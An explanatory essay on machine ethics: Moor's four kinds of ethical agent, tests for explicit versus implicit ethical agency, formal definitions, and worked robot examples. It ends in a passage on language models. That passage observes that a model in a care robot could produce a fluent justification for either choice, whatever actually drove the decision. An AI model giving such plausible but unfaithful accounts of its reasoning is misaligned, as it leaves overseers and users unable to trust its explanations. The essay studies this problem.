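# Explicit ethical agents and the requirement that social robots actively avoid harm

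## Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

An explicit ethical agent is a machine that identifies the ethically relevant facts of a situation and applies principles or norms to them to decide what to do. The term comes from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, who in 2006 distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. The first kind merely has good or bad effects on people. The second has safeguards that its designers built in. Explicit ethical agents, the third kind, reason from principles. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness and free will. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz later argued that robots living among people have to be explicit ethical agents, because built-in safeguards fail in situations that no designer foresaw, and people then get hurt, physically or emotionally.

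DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, uses "robot" for a programmable machine that interacts with its environment through sensors. A social robot is one that deals with people through speech, gesture, facial expression or other social behaviour, such as a companion for someone who lives alone. "Autonomy" has a less demanding meaning here than in moral philosophy. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, adopt a definition from computer science, on which a computer is autonomous when it can follow a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings without live human input. A car that finds its own way along many different roads is autonomous in this sense, but a robot that can only drive one preset route, or that a person steers by remote control, is not. A norm is a shared rule about what people may, must or must not do in a kind of situation, like the rule against reading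 other people's letters. Homes have many norms, and an autonomous robot in one will eventually face a morally charged situation, in which some available action, or doing nothing, could harm someone or break a norm.

Machine ethics is the study of how machines could themselves behave ethically. Earlier work on computers and ethics had mostly dealt with how responsibly people use machines. The field took shape at a symposium held by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in the autumn of 2005. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, helped to organise it, and their *Robot Be Good* describes it as the first international symposium on the subject. The proceedings (AAAI, 2005) contain a plan for a utilitarian mobile robot, a paper on "deontological" (duty-based) machine ethics, a discussion of "the paradox of social robotics" and the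 first version of Moor's paper. Bill Hibbard, whose own paper had been rejected, complained in his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that all but one of the papers on implementation used logic and that none considered reinforcement learning, which he held to be the essence of intelligence. The exception, by Marcello Guarini, trained a neural network.

The organisers and contributors had practical reasons for urgency. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, mention that South Korea had enlisted more than 30 companies and 1,000 scientists to put a robot in every home by 2010. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, pointed to driverless trains, whose control systems take no account of ethics. Their article appeared in the same special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* as the finished version of Moor's, *The Nature, Importance, and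 Difficulty of Machine Ethics*. Moor restated and defended his scheme in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) and again, for general readers, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). People still use the scheme. Czyszczoń (2025), for example, examines how well the four categories serve regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

### The four kinds

Ethical impact agents are agents whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Nearly any robot could qualify in this weakest sense. A digital watch also qualifies if it leads its owner to be on time for appointments. Another of Moor's examples is the robotic camel jockey. In the Gulf states, where camel racing is an old tradition, the jockeys were commonly children, because camels run faster with a light rider. Many of these children were slaves or close to it. The University of Oxford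 (2017) records that the robots were welcomed, including in a headline that called them "the robots that fight for human rights". The robot's design need not refer to children or slavery. Its impact is good only because it replaced these children, and would be less good if they ended up somewhere no better.

Anderson and Anderson (2011), in their *Introduction* to a part of their anthology on machine ethics, report that Moor's 2006 article began with an even weaker category than impact agents. These "normative agents" are computers that people can judge by how well they do their job, such as proving theorems or keeping an aeroplane on course. Neither normative agents nor impact agents have any ethics built into them.

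Designers build ethical considerations into implicit ethical agents, usually for safety or security. Aircraft carry devices that warn pilots when the ground is near or another plane is approaching on a collision path. A cash machine has to give out the right amount of money, so it checks the available funds and often limits daily withdrawals. Moor speaks of "designed reflexes" and of a built-in virtue that comes from particular programming and hardware rather than habit. In Formosa and Ryan's example, a plain kettle that can burn your hand is an ethical impact agent, and adding a circuit-breaker that cuts the power when the kettle draws too much current makes it an implicit ethical agent.

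Moor defines explicit ethical agents as those that can identify what is ethically relevant in many different situations, work with it, and arrive at "sensitive determinations" about what to do. When principles conflict, they can work out a resolution that fits the facts. Unlike implicit agents, which respond automatically to a fixed situation, they have general principles that they adjust or interpret to suit different situations. Moor's most fully developed example is a disaster-relief robot. He wrote that the human relief effort after Hurricane Katrina destroyed much of New Orleans was incompetent, with poor coordination of information and poor distribution of goods. A robot could keep track of very large amounts of information and contact outlets that could send help at once, but it might have to decide whom to help first. Automatic responses would not be enough for such triage, because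 it involves weighing people's needs against each other in combinations that nobody could list beforehand.

Moor left the question of how a machine would acquire ethical knowledge to experiment. Programmers might write a large script that selects the relevant kinds of information and processes them into defensible judgments. They might instead train a neural network, or use a genetic algorithm, which breeds better programs from a population of worse ones. In 2007 Moor listed these as alternatives; by 2009 he thought the script was "perhaps the best way". Formosa and Ryan distinguish explicit agents that handle the moral problems of one domain from general-purpose agents that could handle almost any moral problem, including those no one designed them for. They think simple machines of the first kind can be built now and the general-purpose kind is much further off.

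Full ethical agents, like capable explicit agents, make ethical judgments about a wide variety of situations and can often justify them. They also have the metaphysical features that people ordinarily ascribe to one another: consciousness, free will, and intentionality, which is the capacity of mental states to be about something. Moor's prime example is a normal adult human. He called the question of whether a robot could ever be a full ethical agent a "wonderfully speculative topic", and one that machine ethics does not need to settle in order to proceed.

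Agents can also be unethical. A spam zombie is a personal computer that a virus has configured to send junk e-mail to large numbers of people. Moor classes it as an implicit unethical agent because its vice is built in, as the cash machine's virtue is. His other example, the hypothetical "Goodman agent", compares dates but stores only the last two digits of the year, so it treats 2001 as earlier than 1999. This fault is known as the millennium bug. The agent was an ethical impact agent until 2000 and an unethical impact agent from then on, although its program had not changed. The name refers to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, presumably because the application of his invented colour word "grue" also depends on a date. A machine's effects can go from good to bad because its circumstances change, which is a problem for anyone who relies on safeguards fixed at the factory. Moor gives no example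 of an explicit unethical agent, but his scheme allows for one, such as a machine that reasons carefully from a bad principle.

One agent can be of several kinds at once. A cash machine is an ethical-impact agent because it affects people, and its safeguards also make it an implicit ethical agent. A care robot might be both explicit and implicit if it weighs whether to wake its owner for her medicine and also has a fixed cut-out that stops its arm whenever the arm meets resistance. Formosa and Ryan number the kinds as levels one to four, which is convenient, but the numbers don't imply that the levels are evenly spaced. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, thinks robots have already reached the explicit kind but sees a huge gap between that and full ethical agency. Moor allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be only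 a matter of degree.

### Acting from ethics, and the intentional stance

Moor uses a distinction that Kant made famous to mark the step from safeguards to reasoning. Explicit ethical agents act *from* ethics, not merely *according to* it. Formosa and Ryan apply this to the cash machine. The machine hands over the right sum because someone hard-coded it to do so. Its behaviour agrees with honesty, but no consideration of honesty helps produce it. In an explicit agent, some representation of the principle would have to help produce the behaviour.

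For Kant, acting from duty depends on motive, and a robot may well have no motives in his sense. Moor needs a less demanding reading of acting from duty, and he takes it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett describes three ways to predict what a complicated system will do. One can start from its physical make-up and the laws of nature (the physical stance), from what its hardware and software are designed to do (the design stance), or from the assumption that it is a rational creature with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). The three are consistent with one another and differ in their level of abstraction. Repairing a fault usually requires the design or physical stance, but both are too cumbersome for everyday prediction, so people adopt the intentional stance without noticing. Moor's example is a word processor that corrects a misspelling. Its user might say that it "believes"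 another spelling is right and has the goal of removing errors. The user can predict the program well in these terms without supposing that it really believes anything.

On this approach, an explicit ethical agent is a machine whose behaviour people can predict and explain from its belief in certain ethical principles, its understanding of the facts and its desire to do the right thing. People can also use this approach to test the machine, by checking whether it makes appropriate decisions and justifies them well. They can leave its circuitry to the engineers unless something goes wrong.

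However, the intentional stance applies just as easily to the cash machine, which one can say wants its customers to get what they are owed. The stance is therefore useful for describing and examining an explicit ethical agent once somebody has built one, but it cannot show that a given machine belongs in the class. Moor's own summary in 2007 is no stricter, since it includes a machine that has general principles "or at least act[s] as if it had" them. This wording lets him set aside the question of real beliefs, but it makes the boundary of the class vaguer.

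### Why Moor made the explicit agent the target

Moor recommended that researchers treat explicit ethical agents as the central case. He thought full ethical agents were too ambitious a goal for the time being, and that anyone who aimed only at implicit ones would "be content with too little". Explicit agents are sophisticated enough to be philosophically interesting and practically important, but not so sophisticated that they might never exist. In 2007 he considered them futuristic, and he took his examples from fiction, mainly Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult a set of laws before they act.

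Moor had two further reasons. The practical reason is that robots are becoming more autonomous, so their makers will have to give them more and more ethical capabilities. By 2009 he had added that robot ethics "simply cannot be avoided", citing predator drones and battlefield robots operating where civilians are present. The theoretical reason is that trying to program an ethical theory forces people to state it exactly, which would improve the theory even if the resulting robot never left the laboratory.

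The practical reason is the one that matters for social robots, but it is weaker than it looks. As machines become more autonomous, engineers may well have to build more ethical considerations into them, but it does not follow that the machines have to reason about those considerations. Engineers could respond to each new danger with another safeguard, producing a very elaborate implicit agent. Moor asserts that this would not be enough, and his remark that explicit agents can resolve conflicts between principles hints at why. However, he does not show that safeguards must eventually prove inadequate, which Scheutz's argument tries to do.

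### Six obstacles and Moor's replies

Moor discussed six things that might prevent anyone from building ethical robots. Two are metaphysical, two are ethical, and two are epistemological, meaning they concern what a robot could know.

Moor questions whether a machine must be aware of what it is doing to do ethics, although the lack of consciousness looks like a major hurdle. A chess computer, for example, plays chess without being conscious. Moor says the crucial thing is that the robot receives all the necessary information and processes it in an acceptable manner.

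Moor asks why ethics should require free will. The usual thought, as he reconstructs it, is that humans must overcome a weak or base nature, resisting temptation and self-interest, to act well. But robots need not be given such a nature, so ethical robots might be "more like angels than us". He also points out that nobody says a program cannot play championship chess because its moves are causally determined. An essay against machine ethics, hosted by AI4Europe, gives another reason to require free will, which Moor's reply does not address. It argues that an agent can have obligations only if it is responsible for what it does, and that people are responsible for an action when they could have done otherwise and knew what they were doing. Even a robot that always behaves well meets neither condition.

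Moor argues that even if no algorithm for ethics yields the right act in every situation, people still act ethically by some procedure, and a robot might follow a similar one. Robots, like people, do not have to be perfect to be competent, and computers often find acceptable answers to problems for which no algorithm gives the best one. Formosa and Ryan add a parallel that Moor did not have in 2007. Machines have become expert at the board game Go, even though people struggle to write down how to be an expert at it.

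Holding a robot responsible is harder, because praising or punishing it seems pointless. Himma explains in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can have conscious states such as pride and shame. Moor suggests in passing that robots might learn through something like praise and punishment. His more direct answer is that an ethical robot short of full agency would have no rights, so its owners may hold it causally responsible for what it did and repair it so that it does better. This is a sensible policy for faulty machines, but even a loose roof tile can be causally responsible for an injury. If a robot has only causal responsibility, the moral responsibility for an injury lies with its makers, owners or operators, and Moor does not divide it among them.

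Robots also lack empathy, and so might overlook human needs. Moor calls this an important insight, since much of what people understand about each other depends on their own emotional states. Engineers might one day give robots emotions. Short of that, they could give a robot a theory of human needs, including the behavioural signs to watch for, so that it can infer what it cannot feel. This reply matters a great deal for social robots, which need some way to detect distress if they are to avoid causing it. A robot that relies on a list of signs will miss distress that people hide well, though humans with working empathy miss it too.

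Moor thought the most serious obstacle was probably computers' lack of common sense. Ethics often depends on common sense, and computers work best in well-defined domains and not very well in open, unpredictable ones. He gave two replies. The first was that robots were improving, since autonomous cars could already travel on most roads, across deserts and through mountain tunnels. The second was that a robot without common sense, though worse than a human in many settings, might do well enough in a few, possibly including disaster relief. Unlike the other objections, this one concerns the state of engineering, so it can become outdated. Computers that converse fluently on almost any subject have since removed part of the difficulty Moor described in 2007. His second reply suits a machine with one job, but a robot that lives with a family has no single job and no limited set of situations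 to handle.

### How far the chess comparison reaches

Formosa and Ryan report that Moor uses chess in his 2006 article to explain what an explicit agent is. A classic chess program represents the current board and the legal moves, and calculates a good next move. An explicit ethical agent would similarly represent an ethically significant situation and some rules, norms or virtues, and calculate what it is good to do. Moor also uses chess to set aside consciousness and free will.

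The chess analogy works well as an explanation, and it even clarifies the difference between acting from ethics and acting according to it. A chess program may play its first ten moves from a stored table of openings and only then begin to search. The table and the search can produce the same move, but only the search evaluates the position. A machine with only safeguards is like a program with only the table, which plays soundly until the opponent makes a move that the table doesn't cover.

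The comparison is weaker as an argument that consciousness does not matter. A chess move is the same move whoever makes it and whatever goes on inside them. The rules settle which moves are legal, everything relevant is on the board, and checkmate settles who won. The game therefore determines what counts as adequate information and as processing it well, which are the two things Moor says the program needs. In ethics, finding out which facts are relevant is often the hard part. If a patient does not answer a care robot's question, the robot has to decide whether the silence means consent, tiredness or fear, and what it should do next depends on which it is. Ethics also has no equivalent of checkmate. Moor concedes that people judge ethical decisions by "somewhat fuzzy standards" that leave room for disagreement. Someone who believes that only a being capable of suffering can properly recognise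 suffering will deny that an unconscious machine could ever process the information acceptably, and the chess comparison does not show that this is wrong.

The parallel with Go has the same problem. A program that learns Go by playing can learn from the final score, but a program that learns ethics has only what people say about examples. Formosa and Ryan accept this, and describe systems that would learn from the moral judgments of experts or crowds. They can also point to a fair amount of agreement for such systems to learn. Every plausible ethical theory condemns killing people purely for fun, and there is broad though not universal consensus on the rules of war and the principles of medical ethics. Chess offers no help with common sense, the obstacle Moor ranked highest, because a chess program deals only with sixty-four squares and never needs it.

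The comparison does support the more modest claim that a machine does not need consciousness to make a good decision when people agree on what that decision would look like and the machine can get the relevant facts. This may be all that a social robot's makers need for the easier situations it handles.

### Competence and permission

Moor insists that even if a robot's decisions in some area have proved as good as those of thoughtful people, it remains an open question whether anyone should let it decide. A robot may be competent to judge what a woman should have for her next meal, but she would still want to choose for herself, probably with good reason. People do not usually let other adults make their ethical decisions for them, so they have no reason to let robots do so more freely. A robot's competence should be established with evidence, case by case, but whether to let it decide depends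 on the values of the people concerned.

Moor argues, however, that in some situations the humans in charge may be too biased or too incompetent to be fair and efficient, and that there could then be a good ethical argument for putting a robot in their place. His example is again Katrina. The meal is one adult's own business, whereas in disaster relief many strangers have claims on the same scarce goods, and none of them has a right to decide the matter alone. Moor does not spell out this difference, but it explains his verdicts better than competence does. Much of what happens in a home is like the meal in this respect. Even if a robot correctly works out that a third glass of wine will harm its owner, that does not give it the right to pour the wine away.

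### The bright line

Some philosophers would reject most of the scheme because they see a bright line between full ethical agents and everything else. Moor divided their position into two claims in the 2006 article. The first is that only full ethical agents can be ethical agents. The second is that no machine can become a full ethical agent, because no machine can have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Together, the claims imply that no machine can ever be an ethical agent. Either claim alone is compatible with machines being ethical agents, since the first allows that a machine might become a full agent and the second allows that it might be an explicit one.

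Moor concluded that neither form of the argument rules out machine ethics, and his later essays respond to both claims. He thought robots were unlikely to become full ethical agents in the foreseeable future, if ever, but he designed his recommendation not to depend on whether they do. Against the claim that only full agents count, he treats the ethical quality of lesser agents as obvious. Cash machines and warning devices are ethically important, and people can gather evidence about how well an explicit agent decides, as they do with one another.

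Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, thinks that this second answer fails. He argues that only full agents count and that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. He does not dispute Moor's refusal to rule out full ethical agency in machines. On his view, moral machines are possible, but they would have to be full moral agents. A device that models moral behaviour, or that people can use in morally charged ways, does not qualify.

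The chess comparison is again open to doubt. A program that models chess-playing does play chess, because playing consists only of making the moves, but a computer model of a storm produces no rain. Moor needs moral behaviour to be enough like chess, at least for limited purposes, while Wandmacher needs it to be more like the storm. Which of them is right depends on whether an action's moral character comes from what it does for people and the principles that produced it, or from someone having intended it.

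Formosa and Ryan argue for building machines that reason morally, but they agree with Wandmacher about the bottom of Moor's scale. They say that calling a plain kettle an agent "makes little sense", because a kettle does not act in any meaningful way. They reserve "artificial moral agent", the usual term in this debate for a machine that can reason morally without a human's live input, for Moor's explicit and full agents. But their reason for excluding the kettle does not exclude the disaster-relief robot, which takes in information, makes its own judgments and adapts them to new circumstances. Anyone who denies that this robot is an agent has to hold that agency requires consciousness or something close to it.

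Other philosophers have tried to move the line or do without it. Floridi and Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, count as a moral agent anything that can in principle be a source of moral action. Their definition does not mention consciousness. Brey (2014) calls artefacts "moral factors" rather than agents, and proposes to study them as components of a network of people and things that affect the network's moral outcomes. Brey's vocabulary can describe everything Moor says about watches, camel jockeys and cash machines without the word "agent".

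If Wandmacher is right, a robot cannot itself have an obligation to avoid harm, and "a social robot must avoid harm" is shorthand for what its builders and operators owe to the people around it. Moor could accept that, since he already declines to blame explicit agents or grant them rights. The essay that AI4Europe hosts goes further and suggests a "real" machine ethics addressed to human designers and users. Designers who take that advice still have to decide whether their robot should weigh harms for itself or only stop at limits they set.

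## How to tell an explicit ethical agent from an implicit one

Specialists disagree about where Moor's line between implicit and explicit agents falls, even for machines they know well. In 2018 the computer scientist Marija Slavkovik co-wrote two papers that classify the same two systems differently. One system is Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", software that vetoes a weapon's proposed use of lethal force if it would break the laws of war. The other, ETHAN, chooses between emergency plans. In one scenario, it turns an unmanned aircraft left, damaging the aircraft and airport equipment, rather than turn right and risk hitting people or carry on and risk hitting a manned aircraft. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, give both systems as examples of implicit agents. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018), in *Machines That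 Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, discuss both as explicitly ethical.

Whether a machine counts as an explicit or implicit ethical agent depends largely on the test used. Moor looked for ethical principles inside the machine. Anderson and Anderson wanted the machine to justify its choices. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues judge the machine from outside, by how it sorts its options and what its maker can promise about it.

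### Principles inside the machine

To apply Moor's test, someone has to inspect how the machine works and find an ethical principle that it computes with. *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, by the computer scientist Louise Dennis, defines more exactly what to look for. It describes an ethical reasoner as a function that takes a description of the situation, a set of possible actions, and an "ethical encoding", which is a stored set of rules or utilities. The function returns the set of actions that the reasoner recommends or allows.

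ETHAN encodes a ranking of concerns, such as killing being worse than stealing and stealing being worse than lying. The program compares two plans by the worst concern that each violates and the other does not. If these are equally bad, it chooses the plan with fewer violations. An engineer could swap stealing and lying in the ranking without changing the rest of the program, and its choices would change to match. This is good evidence that the program uses the ranking to choose.

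Like ETHAN's concerns, a cash machine's daily withdrawal limit is a stored value, and the machine's behaviour changes when the bank changes it. Yet Moor classed the cash machine as implicit. To the program, ETHAN's concerns are only labels, even if we see ethical content in them and only a number in the withdrawal limit.

One floor cleaner stops when its bumper touches something. A second has a list of things to avoid, which includes toddlers. A third has a rule against moving towards any living thing that is close to a drop. A fourth has a rule against causing injury, and estimates how likely each movement is to injure someone. The first cleaner's stop is plainly a designed reflex, and the fourth has a good claim to be an explicit ethical agent, but each cleaner differs from the next mainly in how general its rule is. These cases support Moor's concession in 2007 that the difference between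 implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree. Moor omitted this remark from his 2009 version for general readers, though he did not argue there for a sharper line.

Dennis also considers a machine that learns its behaviour from a reward function, a formula that scores what the machine does during training. A programmer may write the formula by hand and include a heavy penalty for injuring people. After training, the machine may keep well away from toddlers even though it no longer contains the penalty or anything else that looks like a principle. Whether it acts on ethical principles depends on what it learned in training, and engineers often cannot tell.

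Dyrkolbotn and colleagues object to any test that depends on an agent's internal logic. They argue that artificial agents are too complex and opaque for people to predict their behavior from that logic, so a regulator could not use such a test. They also criticize Moor for never clarifying the word "ethical". They use it to mean a concrete set of expectations that people have of a machine, not a philosophical theory that the machine implements.

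### Justifying a choice

In their 2007 article, Anderson and Anderson accept Moor's distinction but emphasise whether the machine or its programmer makes the ethical judgment, and whether the machine can justify it. An explicit agent can explain why an action is right or wrong by appealing to a principle. They think people have good reason not to accept a machine as an ethical agent if it gives correct answers because of its programming or training but has no principle to appeal to.

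Like Moor, they appeal to Kant, and they take acting from duty to mean consciously following a principle. The comparison with Kant fits Moor's test better than theirs. Kant's shopkeeper charges everyone a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Even if he defended his prices with an excellent speech about honesty, he would not be acting from duty. He differs from a dutiful shopkeeper in his motive, and an explanation he gives afterwards is at best evidence of that motive.

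Anderson and Anderson probably meant to exclude such cases, since they also require the machine to cite a principle "that it is following". But with this clause, justification is no longer an independent test, because someone still has to find out whether the machine followed the principle, and that depends on what happened inside it.

For some machines this is easy. The Andersons' program GenEth scores two options on ethical features, such as physical harm, and then applies a principle to determine which duties matter more. As Dennis and Slavkovik describe it, the program explains a choice by giving the scores and the principle. The program used both to make the choice, so the explanation must be accurate.

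In more opaque machines, the explanation may not match the process that produced the act. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues rely on a point from the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List, that several ethical theories can recommend the same acts for different reasons. If a cleaner stops for a toddler, a utilitarian would approve because a fall would cause suffering, and a believer in rights would approve because nobody may endanger a child to clean a floor. A cleaner that mistook the toddler for furniture would also stop. An observer cannot tell from the act alone which of these descriptions is true of the machine, so a program that is good at rationalising could give a respectable reason for almost anything it did. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues conclude that the ability to give ethical justifications is not sufficient for explicit agency. It does not seem necessary either, since a floor cleaner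 could weigh injuries carefully without being able to explain its decisions.

### The 2018 definition

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues describe the machine as an outside observer would, and start with two informal conditions for explicit agency. First, observers must have a theory of which actions are ethical in the situation, and it must partly predict the machine's behaviour, better than any other known theory does. Second, observers must be unable to guarantee that the machine will always choose one of those actions. A learning algorithm whose behaviour fits no theory of ethical action fails the first condition, because it is autonomous but not sufficiently ethical. If someone can guarantee a machine's good behaviour, it fails the second, since it is ethical but not sufficiently autonomous. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues use autonomy to mean roughly unpredictability, and do not try to define it formally.

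The formal version starts with the set A of actions open to the machine at a given moment. It considers these actions from two points of view, the machine's own (α), which in practice is its developer's, and the objective one (β), which represents people's ethical expectations.

- x ∼α y means that actions x and y are ethically equivalent from the machine's point of view, and x ∼β y means that they are objectively equivalent.
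- Gα is the set of actions that the machine treats as permitted, and Gβ is the set of objectively permitted actions.
- C is the set of actions that count as evidence of a malfunction, because they show that the machine does not work as its manufacturer promised.

The definition also assumes that any action objectively equivalent to a permitted action is permitted, and that no permitted action is a malfunction (C ∩ Gβ = ∅).

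A machine is implicitly ethical in the situation if:

- (I1) x ∼β y for all x and y in Gα. All the actions that the machine permits are objectively equivalent.
- (I2) A ∖ Gα = C. The actions that it does not permit are exactly those that would be malfunctions.
- (I3) Gα ⊆ Gβ. Everything that it permits is objectively permitted.

It is explicitly ethical if:

- (E1) whenever x is in Gα and x ∼β y, y is also in Gα. If the machine permits an action, it permits all objectively equivalent ones.
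- (E2) whenever x is in Gβ and x ∼α y, y is also in Gβ. The machine never treats a permitted action and a forbidden one as equivalent.
- (E3) (A ∖ Gβ) ∖ C ≠ ∅. The machine could do at least one forbidden thing without malfunctioning.

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues prove that no machine can be both an explicit and an implicit ethical agent in the same situation. Their conditions require an implicit agent to permit exactly the objectively permitted actions, although they describe it as permitting a subset of them, which suggests that a cautious machine that forgoes some harmless options could qualify. By I2, every action outside Gα is a malfunction. No malfunction is objectively permitted, so Gβ ⊆ Gα. I3 gives the other direction, so Gα = Gβ. A cleaning robot that refuses to enter any room with a child in it, even when it could safely clean the far corner, is therefore not an implicit agent under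 this definition, although one would expect such overcaution from built-in safeguards.

### A floor cleaner at the top of the stairs

The paper's example is a robotic floor cleaner that might push a toddler down some stairs. Suppose the cleaner can go round the child, stop, or push past, so A = {round, stop, push}. Going round and stopping are equally acceptable, and pushing past is forbidden. The cleaner's software sorts the options the same way, so Gα = Gβ = {round, stop}. The manufacturer might guarantee that the cleaner never pushes past a child, in which case doing so would be a defect, or it might guarantee nothing.

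| Condition | With the guarantee, C = {push} | Without it, C = ∅ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I1: the permitted options are equivalent | holds | holds |
| I2: A ∖ Gα = C | holds | fails |
| I3: Gα ⊆ Gβ | holds | holds |
| E1: Gα includes all equivalents | holds | holds |
| E2: permitted and forbidden stay apart | holds | holds |
| E3: (A ∖ Gβ) ∖ C ≠ ∅ | fails | holds |

The cleaner is an implicit agent with the manufacturer's guarantee and an explicit one without it, even though its sensors, its software and the choice it makes are the same in both columns.

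The definition has another odd result for machines that do no ethical sorting, for which Dyrkolbotn and colleagues stipulate that α = β and that Gα is empty. E1 then holds trivially, E2 reduces to the background assumption about Gβ, and E3 holds as long as the manufacturer guarantees nothing. So a cleaner that cannot tell a child from furniture is an explicit ethical agent if it comes without a guarantee. This contradicts the paper's informal account, which excludes machines whose behaviour fits no ethical theory. Requiring Gα to have members could fix this problem, but not the one with the first cleaner.

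A machine can also be neither implicit nor explicit. Suppose stopping and going round are both permitted, but going round is slightly better because someone might trip over a parked cleaner. With the guarantee in place, I1 fails because the two permitted options are no longer equivalent, and E3 still fails because pushing past is a defect.

### What a guarantee rests on

If the definition is taken literally, the cleaner that changes class with its guarantee is a counterexample to it. The distinction is supposed to describe the kind of ethical decision-making a machine does, which a change in the sales contract cannot alter. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would probably reply that a manufacturer is not free to issue or withdraw guarantees as it likes, because only facts about the machine can justify one. Their text partly supports this. They describe C in terms of what the manufacturer has promised,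 but also as whatever people can explain in terms of a defect. Their informal condition is that observers are *unable* to guarantee good behaviour, which is different from choosing not to.

Dennis and Slavkovik describe establishing such facts by model checking, in which a program takes a model of all a system's possible executions and checks whether some property holds in every one. To check ETHAN, researchers replaced its emergency planner with a component that generated random plans, each labelled with some combination of ethical violations, and the checker covered every combination. ETHAN selected a plan only if all the others violated some more serious concern. If someone had proved a similar property of the floor cleaner, pushing past would be a defect whether or not the manufacturer said so.

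This reply saves the definition from the counterexample but gives up much of the appeal of an external definition. Someone now has to examine a machine's workings, or a model of them, to find out which guarantees they justify. The classification also depends on what people can currently prove, so a better proof technique could reclassify an explicit agent as implicit.

More seriously, the 2018 definition makes a machine less explicit as its reasoning becomes more dependable. ETHAN compares plans by an ethical ranking, but if a proof that it always does so correctly supports a guarantee, it counts as implicit. Dennis and Slavkovik want machines that know right from wrong and are unable to do wrong. No explicit agent could be such a machine under the definition, because E3 requires that it be able to do something forbidden without being defective. The definition is more convincing as a way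 to separate machines whose bad acts result from a defect from those whose bad acts may result from a bad decision, a difference that matters for liability.

### A supplied table of utilities

Anderson and Anderson's 2007 article contains an algorithm for act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best net consequences for everyone affected. For each person and each possible action, the machine receives three numbers: the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (for example, from 2 to −2), its duration in days, and its probability. For each action, it multiplies the three numbers for each person and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total.

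Suppose that if the cleaner stops, the dirty floor has a 0.8 probability of mildly annoying a parent for half a day, which gives a total of −1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4. If the cleaner pushes past, the clean floor has a 0.9 probability of mildly pleasing the parent for half a day (1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45), but there is a 0.1 probability of an injury that hurts the toddler badly for twenty days (−2 × 20 × 0.1 = −4). The total for pushing past is −3.55, so the cleaner stops. It can explain that it chose the action with the greatest net pleasure, and that is the principle it used to choose.

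The cleaner passes Anderson and Anderson's test, but Dyrkolbotn and colleagues hold that a machine which works from a supplied table is only an implicit agent. They would say the same of a machine that inferred the numbers for itself without autonomy. They point out that a calculator also maximises a kind of utility, that of correct arithmetic. A person who calculates badly and always decides wrongly may still be an explicit utilitarian, because she tries to apply utilitarian principles. But their formal definition makes a machine with a supplied table explicit if the table leads it to sort its options correctly and its maker guarantees nothing, because E1, E2 and E3 then all hold.

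Their verdict on the supplied table is plausible. Moor's explicit agents identify the ethically relevant facts as well as applying principles to them, and here the people who filled in the table identified the facts. That is a better reason for the verdict than autonomy, which is a poor one. If autonomy means unpredictability, an engineer could add it by having a random-number generator occasionally overrule the table, and nobody would think that made the machine more ethical.

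Dennis's example of "the smart home that would not evacuate" shows why it matters who sets a machine's values. The home's table gives −1 for having the lights on, −1 for people leaving the house, 10 for people being safe, and either 0 or 2 for people being able to see, depending on the context. One rule is that an action's good consequences must outweigh its bad ones. If seeing is worth 0, switching on the lights scores −1 and the rule forbids it, so during a fire at night people cannot see their way out. If seeing is worth 2, the lights score 1 and the home may switch them on. The home applies its rule correctly in both cases. Whoever set the values made the important ethical judgment, that being able to see matters more in a fire. A machine that worked out the values from its own observations would be a much better candidate for explicit agency, whether or not anyone could predict its choices.

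### Winfield's robot

Winfield's robot simulates each of its possible next actions, predicts the consequences, and chooses an action using rules for minimising harm. Winfield argues on Robohub that the robot is therefore reasoning about ethics and is an explicit ethical agent in Moor's scheme. He concedes that it must follow hard-coded rules and cannot justify its decisions afterwards, and he calls it an "ethical zombie".

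Anderson and Anderson would not call a robot explicit if it could not justify its decisions. Winfield can call such a robot explicit because he reads Moor's scheme differently. He summarizes Moor as distinguishing full ethical agents by their ability to justify moral judgments, but Moor distinguished them by metaphysical features such as consciousness. Moor did think that a robot's justifications would be the best evidence of its competence, but he did not make them part of the definition of an explicit agent.

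Hard-coded rules don't disqualify a robot under Moor's test, since Asimov's robots have theirs imprinted in their brains. The test depends on whether the rules are general and whether the robot applies them to facts it has found for itself. Winfield's robot predicts the dangers itself, so it has more than a reflex. But its rules concern only harm, and it has nothing like respect for people's wishes to weigh against harm, so it can hardly resolve conflicts between principles as Moor expected explicit agents to do. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whom Winfield consulted, judged that the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration, but that this is much weaker than being able to choose the right action all things considered. If the difference between implicit and explicit agents is one of degree, the robot is a very limited explicit agent.

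The 2018 definition does not settle whether this kind of robot is implicit or explicit. Researchers model-checked a simplified version on a five-by-five grid and calculated how likely it was to rescue a person. Dennis and Slavkovik report that the results differed greatly from those of physical experiments, largely because the model's environment did not match the real one. Model checking can show that a robot will try to rescue someone it believes to be in danger, but not that it will notice the person or arrive in time. The robot could count as implicit if a guarantee about its choices is enough, but it could count as explicit if the guarantee has to cover what happens to people, because nobody can guarantee that.

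### Language models and the moral Turing test

Language models, the programs behind current chatbots, learn from large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations, and developers train them further to give useful answers. Suppose a care robot uses one to decide whether to wake its owner for her medicine. The model may decide to let her sleep and add a fluent paragraph about respecting her wishes. Few machines could have produced such a justification when Anderson and Anderson wrote in 2007, but a language model can produce one for almost any choice, including waking her.

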